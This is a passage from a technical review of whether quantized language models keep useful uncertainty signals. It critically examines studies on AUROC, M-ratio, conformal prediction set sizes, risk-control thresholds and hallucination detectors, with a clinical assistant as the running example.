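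Ayadi and colleagues conclude that quantization makes models more robust to such errors. The claim is about copies of the same model, so it matters to the clinic, where people type in a hurry, but the evidence is still thin. The AUROC of the 16-bit 8-billion-weight model varied between kinds of error, with a standard deviation of 0.022 at four errors per question and 0.051 at sixteen. A small average advantage for a 4-bit copy therefore might not hold for the errors that a particular group of users makes.

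### One model at 5 and 16 bits

Cacioli compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its 5-bit copy only after another experiment had failed. In that earlier experiment, Cacioli set out to find the subject in which the model was worst at judging its own answers, then train it on that subject. Tests of the 5-bit copy suggested this was science. Training doubled the average confidence gap between right and wrong science answers, but the results confirmed none of the four planned hypotheses.

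The retrained models were 16-bit files, so Cacioli checked whether the change of format could explain the failure. The model without retraining answered the same 3,000 TriviaQA questions, divided into arts, history, geography and science, at both precisions.

Cacioli used three measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise:

- d' ("d-prime") measures how well an observer tells two kinds of things apart. It treats them as two bell curves of equal width and gives the distance between their peaks in standard deviations, so zero means they overlap completely.
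- Meta-d' starts from confidence. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need to have in order to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the model's confidence does.
- M-ratio is meta-d' divided by d'. At 1, confidence is as informative as the model's performance on the task would predict. A lower value means that confidence is less informative than that, and a higher value means that it is more informative.

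On arts questions, the 5-bit copy had a meta-d' of 0.540 and a d' of 0.891, so its M-ratio (meta-d' / d') was 0.61. The 16-bit model's M-ratio was 0.862 / 0.559 = 1.54. By this measure, arts was the worst subject at 5 bits and the best at 16. The AUROC results were different, as the table shows.

| Subject | Questions | M-ratio, 5 bits | M-ratio, 16 bits | AUROC, 5 bits | AUROC, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
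| Arts | 847 | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 956 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 581 | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 616 | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

The four subjects rank in the same order by AUROC at both precisions. Cacioli concludes that quantization preserves the underlying separation between right and wrong answers, and that M-ratio changes because d' changes by different amounts in different subjects.

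The arts figures support only half of that explanation. From 5 to 16 bits, d' fell by a factor of 1.59, but meta-d' rose by a factor of 1.60. If only d' had changed, the M-ratio would have risen to 0.97 instead of 1.54.

Cacioli also reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the M-ratios at the two precisions. Three subjects moved by one place and arts by three, so the printed ranks actually give a correlation of 1 − 6 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 9) / (4 × 15) = −0.20. With only four subjects, neither number means much. The "restructuring" consists of arts moving from last place to first, while science, geography and history kept the same order relative to each other.

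Chance could explain that move. In the tests that pointed to science, the same model at the same 5-bit precision had an M-ratio of 0.79 for science, the lowest of the four subjects. On the later set of questions, its M-ratio for science was 1.35, the highest of the four. (Cacioli writes that arts came last in both sets, but the figures for the earlier set contradict this.) A measure that can vary this much without a change in precision is poor evidence of what quantization does. Meta-d' is very uncertain with samples of this size. For science, the 95% interval for the difference between training on science alone and training on all four subjects ran from −0.46 to 0.42. By comparison, the arts change between precisions was 0.32.

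The calculation of d' may also be flawed. It should measure how well the model answers, but at 16 bits science had the second-highest accuracy, 70%, and the lowest d'. The d' values follow AUROC more closely than accuracy, which suggests that d' was derived from confidence. If so, M-ratio compares two measures of nearly the same thing.

The AUROC result is more useful, but the perfect rank correlation overstates its strength. Four subjects can be ordered in 24 ways, so two random orderings would match 1 time in 24. At 16 bits, the AUROCs for arts, history and geography were within 0.012 of each other, far too close to establish their order with fewer than 1,000 questions per subject.

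The subjects could also stay in the same order while confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, as would happen if every AUROC fell by 0.1. At 5 bits, AUROC was 0.039 lower for geography, 0.024 lower for science, 0.003 lower for history and 0.030 higher for arts. The simple average fell slightly, from 0.666 to 0.657. Some of the difference may come from sampling, because Cacioli drew the answers at random from the model's probabilities.

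Cacioli's advice to prefer AUROC to M-ratio is therefore sound. But the experiment covers a single model at 5 bits, so it can't establish that confidence still ranks right answers above wrong ones at 4 bits. Cacioli notes that other models and quantization methods also remain untested.

### Other comparisons of a model with its own copy

Tao and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with their quantized versions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The models wrote a short explanation before each answer, and confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the whole response. In five models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, switching to FP8 changed AUROC by at most 0.004. AWQ at 4 bits had a slightly larger effect, reducing AUROC by 0.005 for the 14-billion-weight model and 0.012 for the 32-billion-weight model.

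The larger of these two models shows why calibration and ranking need separate tests. Its AWQ version was slightly more accurate than the original and had a lower ECE (0.135 versus 0.149), but its confidence was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) tested Llama-3-8B at 16, 8 and 4 bits on four sets of free-text questions. One of its measures was average token entropy, the same type of score that Ayadi and colleagues used. The table below lists the 4-bit results alongside those of the other same-model studies. It includes the two small Qwen3 models that Khan and colleagues rounded by the simplest method.

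| Study | Model | Questions | Compressed to | AUROC, 16 bits | AUROC, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | Four multiple-choice tests | 4 bits, round-to-nearest | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Khan and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Four multiple-choice tests | 4 bits, round-to-nearest | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Cacioli | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA, average of four subjects | 5 bits, Q5_K_M | 0.666 | 0.657 |
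| *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* | Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 4 bits | 0.557 | 0.615 |
| *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* | Llama-3-8B | SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 4 bits | 0.590 | 0.620 |
| *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* | Llama-3-8B | BioASQ (biomedicine) | 4 bits | 0.656 | 0.641 |
| *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* | Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions (web searches) | 4 bits | 0.606 | 0.610 |
| Tao and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | MMLU-Pro | 4 bits, AWQ | 0.700 | 0.695 |
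| Tao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | MMLU-Pro | 4 bits, AWQ | 0.688 | 0.676 |

There is good reason to be optimistic about models with 8 billion weights or more. None of their AUROCs in the table fell by more than 0.015 after compression to 4 or 5 bits, and some rose. The studies used different questions, quantizers and ways of computing confidence, so a shared flaw is unlikely to have hidden a large loss in all of them. The only severe loss in the table is in a tiny model whose accuracy also collapsed.

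But the evidence against a moderate loss is much weaker. Neither Cacioli nor Tao and colleagues give error margins for their AUROCs. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* reports margins of about ±0.05, which are larger than almost every change it found.

A difference of 0.05 in AUROC matters. In Khan and T's tests, scoring Qwen3-0.6B's answers by running the model on each question again with the options reordered gave an AUROC of 0.732, compared with 0.682 for the original scoring method. At a 50% answer rate, accuracy was 66.2% with the new method and 62.3% with the original. A quantized copy could therefore lose several points of accuracy on the answers it shows, and a study with margins of 0.05 might not detect the loss.

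AUROC values before quantization are also low and depend heavily on the set-up. Ayadi and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.715 for the 16-bit Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA using average token entropy, while *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* reports 0.557 for the same model, dataset and type of score. That gap is larger than any effect of quantization in the table. A signal that starts at 0.557 barely separates right answers from wrong ones, so a developer should look for a better signal before worrying about the number of bits.

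A higher AUROC after compression doesn't guarantee that abstention works better. On the SQuAD questions, Llama-3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.590 to 0.620 at 4 bits, but its average accuracy across all answer rates fell from 0.645 to 0.616. Both changes are within the margins of error, but they can easily occur together because the compressed model may rank its answers better while getting fewer of them right. Its users would then see more mistakes at the same answer rate.

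## Tests that turn uncertainty into sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction lets a system return a set of possible answers, rather than using its confidence in a single answer to decide whether to show it or abstain. The method chooses the sets so that they contain the true answer at a target rate, such as 90%. Coverage is the share of sets that actually contain it. A model tends to return one answer when it is confident and several when it is unsure, so researchers use the average set size to measure uncertainty.

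### How split conformal prediction works

The standard version, split conformal prediction, sets a threshold on labelled questions and then applies it to new ones. For a 90% target, it has three steps:

1. Run the model on n labelled questions and give each a score of 1 minus the probability of the true answer. A high score means that the model gave the true answer little probability.
2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
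3. For each new question, compute the same score for every option and return all options that score no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the clinic has 19 labelled questions. Then k = 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the three highest scores are 0.71, 0.80 and 0.93, the 18th smallest is 0.80, so the assistant returns every option with a probability of at least 0.20. For a new question with option probabilities of 0.50, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.10, it returns the first two. For one with 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, it returns only the first.

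The method works because the true answer to a new question is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. The answer passes if it ranks from 1st to 18th, which happens 18 times in 20. With fewer than nine labelled questions, k is larger than n, and the program has to return every option.

This argument's only assumption is that the labelled questions and the later ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Random draws from the same pool meet this condition, but a new group of patients may not. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), four of five kidney-disease models met a 90% target on their own test set, but all five fell below 25% on another group. Changing the model can also break the assumption, because a 4-bit copy can give the same question a different score than the 16-bit original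 does.

The guarantee holds even for a poor model, because a model that guesses at random can still reach 90% coverage by returning nearly every option. The guarantee applies only to the average across questions, so coverage can be lower on hard questions and higher on easy ones. Coverage also depends on which labelled questions the developers happened to draw. With 100 of them, true coverage typically varies by about 3 percentage points around the target, and with 1,000 by about 1 point.

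### Set sizes before and after compression

*Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* uses this method to compare 12 models before and after compression. The models have 1 to 70 billion weights and come from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen3, DeepSeek and Falcon families. The five tasks are general knowledge (MMLU), reading comprehension, choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag), choosing a reply in a dialogue and choosing a summary of a document.

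Every question has six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above". For each task, the researchers drew 2,000 questions, using half to set the threshold for a 90% target and the other half for testing. They set a new threshold for each compressed copy.

The results are averages over three prompts and two scoring methods. The first method uses the score described above, and the second adds up the option probabilities from the largest down to that of the true answer. The second often gives larger sets. For the 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B on reading comprehension, the average set had 1.13 options with the first method and 2.65 with the second. This difference is larger than any change that weight-only quantization made to a model's overall average set size.

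The table shows averages over the five tasks.

| Model | Compressed to | Accuracy, 16 bits | Accuracy, compressed | Set size, 16 bits | Set size, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | W4A16, AWQ | 72.5% | 73.2% | 2.17 | 2.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | W4A16, AWQ | 70.4% | 69.6% | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| Llama-2-13B | W4A16, round-to-nearest | 60.7% | 59.5% | 2.60 | 2.79 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | W4A16, round-to-nearest | 77.6% | 71.7% | 1.92 | 2.14 |
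| Llama-2-70B | W4A4, QuaRot | 72.5% | 66.5% | 2.17 | 2.54 |
| Llama-2-13B | W4A4, QuaRot | 60.7% | 45.9% | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| Llama-2-7B | W4A4, QuaRot | 47.1% | 22.0% | 3.09 | 5.65 |

Weight-only quantization did little harm by this measure. In the nine models in the main comparison, it never added more than 0.24 options to the average set. W4A4 added between 0.3 and 2.8 options. The worst case was Qwen3-8B with QuaRot, whose accuracy fell from 70% to 18%.

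A good average can hide changes in individual tasks. The AWQ copy of Llama-2-70B had a higher average accuracy than the original only because it gained 5.6 points on summaries. Without that task, the average would have fallen by half a point.

The researchers conclude that compression can change uncertainty without a matching change in accuracy, that larger models withstand compression better, and that uncertainty tends to jump suddenly as compression increases.

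### Does set size reveal more than accuracy?

Accuracy depends only on which option a model ranks first, but set size also depends on how far down it ranks the true answer. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. When wrong, one always ranks the true answer second and the other always ranks it last. The model that ranks it last will usually need much larger sets.

Set size can therefore reveal damage that accuracy doesn't show. A model that guesses blindly among six options needs an average of 5.4 of them for 90% coverage. A model that has learned only to rule out "I don't know" and "None of the above" needs 3.6. At W4A4, the FlatQuant and QuaRot copies of Llama-2-7B had low accuracies of 29% and 22%. But FlatQuant's average set had 3.75 options and QuaRot's had 5.65, which suggests that the QuaRot copy could no longer rule out even the two filler options.

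Most of the large increases in set size, however, came with drops in accuracy that an accuracy test would have caught. Accuracy fell and the sets grew in all 45 combinations of the three Llama-2 models, three W4A4 methods and five tasks. Lower accuracy alone tends to produce larger sets, because the program has to go further down the list of answers to include the true one often enough.

The relationship between set size and accuracy is looser for weight-only quantization. The two moved in opposite directions, as one would expect, in 27 of the corresponding 45 combinations, and in the same direction in 17. Many of these changes are too small to mean much with 1,000 test questions.

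A few cases do support the first conclusion. On HellaSwag, AWQ raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy from 59.6% to 61.2% but also increased its average set from 2.83 to 3.13 options. Coverage fell slightly, so the larger sets didn't come from a stricter threshold. On summaries, however, a developer who checked only set size would have missed most of Llama-2-7B's loss of accuracy under AWQ. Its accuracy fell by 15 points, from 46.8% to 31.8%, while its average set grew only from 3.24 to 3.45 options.

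Coverage does not measure the damage from quantization, because resetting the threshold restores coverage by construction. The copy of Llama-2-7B quantized with QuaRot answered only 22% of questions correctly, but its coverage was 92% to 94% on every task.

The evidence that larger models' answer sets grow less under quantization is good for W4A4 but weak for weight-only quantization. With QuaRot, the average set grew by 2.56 options for the 7-billion-weight Llama-2, 0.72 for the 13-billion and 0.37 for the 70-billion. With round-to-nearest at W4A16, the increases were 0.04, 0.19 and 0.06. In the Llama-3 family, the 70-billion-weight model's sets grew the most under that method, by 0.22, compared with 0.01 for the 8-billion and 0.03 for the 1-billion. The 1-billion model was right on only 29% of questions before quantization, so quantization could do little further harm.

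The evidence for sudden jumps comes mostly from pruning rather than quantization. When the researchers pruned Llama-3.1-8B, its average answer set on reading comprehension grew slowly from 1.89 options to 2.06 as they deleted up to 40% of the weights, then jumped to 2.53 at 50%. But accuracy also fell sharply at that last step, from 81% to 59%.

They tested intermediate precisions on only one model, Llama-2-7B. With QuaRot applied to both weights and activations, the average set had 3.33 options at 8 bits (47.2% accuracy), 3.35 at 6 bits (45.4%) and 5.65 at 4 bits (22.0%). The 8-bit copy is another example of larger sets at unchanged accuracy, since the 16-bit model averaged 3.09 options and scored 47.1%. Sets grew sharply between 6 and 4 bits for this model and method, but we can't infer from that where other models would fail or how weight-only formats would behave.

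Some of the results are unreliable. The 16-bit Qwen3-32B had 65% coverage on MMLU questions and 81% on summaries, against a target of 90%. With 1,000 test questions, those gaps are far too large to be chance, so something probably went wrong in the procedure. One pruned copy of Qwen3-8B returned one option per question and had about 12.5% coverage. Falcon-7B was close to guessing at 16 bits, so we can learn little from its quantized copy. Eight of the 12 models date from 2023 or 2024.

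The benchmark therefore supports W4A16 as the safer choice over W4A4. It gives weaker evidence that quantized models with good accuracy often have damaged uncertainty estimates. The average set size also doesn't show how often the set contains only one answer, which would be useful for a clinic to know. Two models can both average 2.2 options even if one gives a single answer much more often.

### Setting a new threshold limits errors but reduces answers

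The version of conformal prediction described here needs a fixed list of options. It could suit an assistant that chooses between triage categories, but not one that answers in free text. Researchers have developed other versions for free text. A related method, conformal risk control, keeps the single answer and sets an abstention threshold to limit the error rate among the answers shown. This method is closer to how the clinic's assistant works.

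*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tests this method on quantized models. The researchers split the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge into random halves 500 times, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. For each possible threshold, they counted the errors among the answers the system would have shown and calculated a 95% upper limit on the true error rate. They chose the threshold that allowed the most answers while keeping this limit at or below 10%.

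The upper limit makes the method cautious when data are scarce. Even if the system makes no errors, it must answer at least 29 labelled questions before the limit falls below 10%, because 1 − 0.05^(1/29) = 0.098.

The next table gives the results with a separate threshold for each precision.

| Model | Bits | Accuracy on all questions | Answer rate | Error rate among answers | Splits with error above 10% |
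|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 87.4% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 86.3% | 81.3% | 7.0% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 84.6% | 75.6% | 6.9% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 82.4% | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 81.8% | 70.2% | 6.8% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 79.3% | 61.8% | 6.5% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16 | 77.7% | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8 | 76.0% | 20.7% | 4.5% | 11% |
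| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 74.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 15% |

With the average error rate held below the limit, quantization left more questions unanswered. Out of 1,000 questions, the 16-bit Qwen3-4B would show about 790 right answers and 59 wrong ones. The 4-bit copy would show about 704 right answers and 52 wrong ones, and would send 93 more questions to a colleague than the 16-bit model.

Gemma's accuracy fell by less than 4 points between 16 and 4 bits, similar to the other models, but the share of questions it answered fell from 29% to 6%, or about 34 of the 586 in each test half. A clinic that tested only accuracy would have expected a slightly worse assistant, but with this threshold it would have had one that rarely answered. Even at 16 bits, Gemma answered too few questions to be a good candidate.

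The guarantee was also weaker in practice than in theory. The method should let the true error rate exceed 10% in at most 5% of splits, but the measured rate exceeded 10% in 8% to 15% of them. The researchers attribute this to the small number of labelled questions. Chance variation in the test halves probably explains part of the gap, since a true error rate just below 10% will sometimes measure higher on a few hundred answers. Searching 100 thresholds for the most permissive one may also contribute, because testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by chance. Quantization isn't the main cause, because the 16-bit models also exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of splits.

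### Reusing the 16-bit threshold

In both studies, each quantized model got its own threshold. The clinic in the earlier example kept its old threshold, which has no such guarantee.

Suppose the 16-bit model gives the true answer a probability of at least 0.20 on 90 of 100 questions, so a cut-off of 0.20 gives 90% coverage. If rounding lowers the true answer below 0.20 on eight of those questions and raises it above 0.20 on two of the other ten, coverage falls to 84%. The assistant would still return lists of a normal length, so staff would have no reason to suspect a change.

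This can happen even if the options stay in the same order. In the earlier question with probabilities of 0.50, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.10, suppose the second option is correct. If the 4-bit copy has sharper probabilities, say 0.73, 0.14, 0.10 and 0.03, the correct answer drops out of the set. If the copy has flatter ones, such as 0.37, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.17, the set grows from two options to three. Sharper probabilities therefore tend to lower coverage, while flatter ones tend to raise it and make the sets larger.

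A program can make the same two changes by dividing the model's scores by a number, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 gives the sharper set of probabilities above, and a temperature of 2 gives the flatter one.

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measured how reusing a threshold after such changes affects coverage. It tested eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights in 12 configurations, combining three precisions (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit NF4) with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. The table shows coverage for NF4 at a temperature of 0.5, averaged over the models, with that configuration's own threshold and with those from the other 11. The target coverage was 90%.

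| Test | Own threshold | Average of the 11 others | Worst of the 11 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard questions with up to ten options) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 topics) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing an action on a phone) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

These losses are serious, but they reflect changes in temperature as well as quantization. Nine of the 11 borrowed thresholds came from a different temperature, and only two came from the same temperature at a different precision. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that either kind of change is enough to cause a mismatch, but the two experiments they cite don't separate the causes, because both average over thresholds that differ in temperature as well as precision. The paper shows precision-only comparisons as individual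 heat map cells and gives no average for them. A clinic therefore can't use the headline figures to estimate how much coverage it would lose by moving from 16 to 4 bits at a fixed temperature.

In the results with matching thresholds, precision alone affected different models in different directions. On DBPedia-14 at a temperature of 0.5, the NF4 copy of Qwen2.5-3B needed an average of 1.66 labels for 90% coverage, while the 16-bit and 8-bit versions averaged 1.13. The NF4 copy of Gemma-2-2B needed fewer labels, 3.5 compared with 4.1. A developer therefore can't correct an old threshold by making it slightly more cautious without measuring which way the scores have moved.

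Borrowed thresholds sometimes raised coverage too. On DBPedia-14, Qwen2.5-7B at NF4 and a temperature of 0.5 had 90.8% coverage with its own threshold and an average of 94.6% with borrowed ones. Its own threshold gave fewer than one label per text on average, so some sets were empty. A program needs a rule for empty sets, such as sending the question to a person.

A developer who doesn't know which configuration will run can use the largest threshold from any of them. This keeps coverage at or above the target in every configuration but makes the sets larger. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU-Pro, averaged over the four temperatures at NF4, it increased the average set from 7.3 options, already too many to be of much help, to 8.8, out of at most ten.

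The researchers who tested conformal risk control warn against reusing a threshold at another precision. They did not test that case, but they did test reusing one after changing the prompt. When they asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step and kept the threshold from the original prompt, 20.3% of the answers shown were wrong, about twice the 10% limit. Setting a new threshold cut this to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. Switching to a more formal wording had almost no effect. Reusing a threshold on a 4-bit copy could have either result, depending on how far quantization moves the model's scores.

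*Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) gives a mathematical limit on the coverage lost to a different kind of compression. Hospitals or other sites score possible answers using their own documents, then round the scores to send them over slow links. The usual coverage guarantee holds if the threshold is set on rounded scores, but not if only the later scores are rounded. In that case, the loss depends on how far the scores move and how many true answers score close to the threshold. For example, if no score moves by more than 0.02 and 3% of true answers score within 0.02 below the threshold, coverage can fall by at most 3 percentage points.

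In Dubey and Huo's experiments, sending scores in 8 bits kept coverage within 0.3 points of full precision. That result doesn't carry over to 8-bit weights. Designers know the largest shift that rounding the scores can cause, but errors from rounded weights pass through many layers, so developers have to measure how far the final scores shift.

Developers can make that measurement without labelled answers if they only want to know whether the quantized model still agrees with the original. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a method for search systems that rank documents. It runs both models on a sample of inputs. For each input, it takes the quantized model's top choice, measures how much quantization changed that choice's lead over each rival, and records the largest change. It then sets a threshold that about 90% of the recorded changes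 don't exceed. After that, only the quantized model runs, and the system accepts its top choice if the lead over the runner-up is at least the threshold.

A top choice can change only if the shift is larger than the new lead. So if the system accepts a changed choice, the shift must also exceed the threshold, which happens on at most about 10% of inputs. The same idea could help a clinic whose staff have already reviewed the 16-bit model's answers. But the 10% is a share of all inputs, so if the system accepts only half of them, up to about a fifth of the accepted answers could differ from the original model's. Agreement also doesn't make an answer right, because the method accepts the original model's mistakes as readily as its correct answers.

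## Hallucination detectors tested on 4-bit models

An assistant that answers in free text, rather than choosing from a list of options, can write a fluent answer that is false, which researchers call a hallucination. A hallucination detector gives each answer a score that should be higher for false answers than for true ones, and the program withholds answers whose score is too high. Detectors use the same signals as other uncertainty estimates, mainly repeated answers, token probabilities and the model's internal values.

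### Four detectors on two small models

Mittal and Mittal tested four detectors on 4-bit NF4 copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each model answered 200 TriviaQA questions without any reference text, then answered each one five more times for the detectors that need samples.

- Token margin uses the token probabilities of the main answer, adjusted for its length.
- Lexical overlap measures how much of its wording the main answer shares with the samples.
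- Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings.
- SelfCheckGPT-NLI uses a second model to find the share of samples that contradict the main answer.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Token margin | 0.72 (0.57–0.84) | 0.89 (0.82–0.95) |
| Lexical overlap | 0.84 (0.75–0.91) | 0.87 (0.77–0.97) |
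| Semantic entropy | 0.69 (0.50–0.86) | 0.89 (0.80–0.96) |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 0.72 (0.54–0.88) | 0.86 (0.72–0.96) |

The detectors' ranking nearly reversed between the two models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. Semantic entropy came last on Llama and first on Qwen. Mittal and Mittal conclude that developers should test detectors on their own model and not rely on a published ranking.

That is good advice, but this experiment barely supports it. Two random orderings of four detectors would disagree at least this strongly one time in six. The scores are also very uncertain, because Llama got only 12 questions right and Qwen only five. For Qwen, moving one right answer from the top of the ranking to the middle lowers AUROC by 0.1, while all four detectors' scores lie within 0.04 of each other.

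Mittal and Mittal also recommend lexical overlap as a low-compute first choice, since it did about as well as the more elaborate detectors. It compares the main answer with the same five samples, although they describe it in one place as needing no sampling. The only computation it avoids is running the second model.

### Accuracies that don't look right

The two models' accuracies, 6.0% and 2.5%, are suspiciously low. Ayadi and colleagues measured 54.9% on TriviaQA for a base Llama model of the same size and 33.8% for one a third as large. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports a score of 0.446 for Llama-3.2-3B even with quantized activations. These other tests may have used easier prompts, but different prompts or 4-bit weights seem unlikely to explain a drop from about 50% to 6%.

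The grading is a more likely cause. Mittal and Mittal's program checked for an exact match with the answer key and, failing that, scored the shared words. If the key has "Paris" and a chat model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the exact match fails. With "the" excluded, one of the five remaining words matches, so the usual word-overlap score is 0.33, which a strict cut-off would reject.

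If Llama's true accuracy was about 45%, it answered about 90 questions correctly, but the program accepted only 12 of those answers. About 78 of the 188 answers labeled as hallucinations would then be correct. The AUROCs would partly measure how well each detector separates short answers from full sentences, which could favor lexical overlap in particular.

Mittal and Mittal found a grading problem on their second benchmark, TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. Their automatic grader scored Llama at 62.0% accuracy and Qwen at 59.5%, but they report that published results for models of this size are below 30%. All the AUROCs were between 0.46 and 0.59. They blame the grader, which compared the words of each answer with the benchmark's multiple-choice options, and they don't use these results to rank the detectors. They did not apply the same check to TriviaQA, where the accuracy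 is too low.

A better grader might not have improved the detectors' TruthfulQA results. A model that has learned a misconception tends to repeat it in every sample and assign it high probability, so detectors that look for disagreement or low confidence can't catch the error.

### Probes on answers supplied by the benchmark

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports much higher scores for hidden-state probes. The study used NF4 versions of three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and up to 400 items from each of four datasets.

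For each question, the benchmark supplied a true answer and a false one. The probes scored these answers rather than ones the models had written. The program ran the question and one of the answers through the model and recorded the internal values at the answer's last token. A linear probe multiplied each value by a learned weight, added up the results and converted the sum into a probability that the answer was true. Aiersilan trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the items and tested it on 20%.

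The study compared the probes with three other methods. Self-consistency measures how much five sampled answers agree, and EigenScore measures how widely the model's internal values vary across ten samples. Attention entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its attention over the text when it processes the last token of the answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the three models.

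| Dataset | Linear probe, best layer | Sampling methods | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.433–0.541 | 0.489–0.603 |
| HaluEval-QA (questions with a reference passage) | 0.997–0.998 | 0.439–0.529 | 0.866–0.941 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.921–0.960 | 0.425–0.527 | 0.580–0.686 |
| Simple facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols | 0.998–1.000 | 0.489–0.528 | 0.639–0.774 |

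The sampling methods could not have done well in this test, because they never used the answer they were supposed to judge. Suppose the question is about the capital of Australia, and the benchmark supplies "Canberra" and "Sydney". If the model answers "Canberra" all five times, both supplied answers get the same perfect self-consistency score. When every question contributes one true and one false answer with equal scores, AUROC is exactly 0.5. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch and expects sampling to do better on answers the model writes itself. The study therefore gives no reason to prefer probes to sampling, although Aiersilan concludes that probes are more effective.

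The probes may also do worse at detecting errors in a model's own answers, which are the errors the clinic's assistant needs to catch. When a benchmark supplies "Sydney" to a model that would have written "Canberra", the model's internal values may reflect the mismatch, and a probe can learn to detect it. If the model itself writes "Sydney", there may be no mismatch, because the model gave "Sydney" the highest probability.

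Other features of the test probably raised the scores:

- Aiersilan balanced true and false answers when dividing the data but did not keep both answers to a question together. A probe could train on one of them and meet the other in the test.
- The simple-facts dataset draws on only 78 facts but contains 200 true statements. Unless the wording varied, many statements appeared more than once, and some probably appeared in both training and test.
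- On HaluEval-QA, the program placed a passage containing the relevant facts before the question. Mittal and Mittal cite earlier work in which a simple text comparison scored almost perfectly on benchmarks that include the answer in the input.

Choosing the best layer after the fact matters less, since Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower the score by at most 0.02. The TruthfulQA result of about 0.91 is the most informative, because the benchmark's false answers are plausible and the model gets no reference passage. It shows that 4-bit models can retain a strong internal difference between true and false answers, at least when the models didn't write the answers themselves.

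### The missing 16-bit comparison

Neither Mittal and Mittal nor Aiersilan ran the same models at 16 bits, so neither study shows what quantization changed. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.69 on the 4-bit Llama. Without a score for the original model, quantization could have lowered that figure a lot or not at all. Aiersilan notes the lack of a direct baseline and points to similar full-precision results from other researchers, but those results come from different models and data.

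A proper comparison also has to measure how often each copy hallucinates. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) counted how often models at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits named nonexistent software packages in shell commands. The rate typically rose by a few percentage points at 8 bits and much more at 4 bits. One exception was a 7-billion-weight model whose rate on one dataset fell from 34% to 10% at 4 bits.

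If a detector catches 80% of false answers and compression raises the number of false answers from 10 to 20 per 100, the detector misses four instead of two, even if its AUROC stays the same.

### Semantic entropy at 16, 8 and 4 bits

Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, come closer to the comparison developers need. They tested six detectors on eight open models with 1 to 13 billion weights, using four question datasets and three precisions. They covered 116 combinations of model, dataset, precision and answer length, but not every possible one.

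One version of semantic entropy weights each answer by its probability instead of counting answers. In one example, a model was asked ten times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It answered "Saudi Arabia" five times and named five other countries once each. Counting the answers gives a semantic entropy of 1.50. Weighting them by probability raises the share of "Saudi Arabia" from 50% to 89% and lowers the entropy to 0.52. Quantization can disturb the weighted version by changing which answers the model writes or the probabilities it assigns to them.

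Vipulanandan and colleagues also propose a detector that estimates how sensitive each answer's probability is to small disturbances, using a calculation borrowed from quantum physics that runs on an ordinary computer. It then adjusts the less stable probabilities toward greater uncertainty before computing the entropy.

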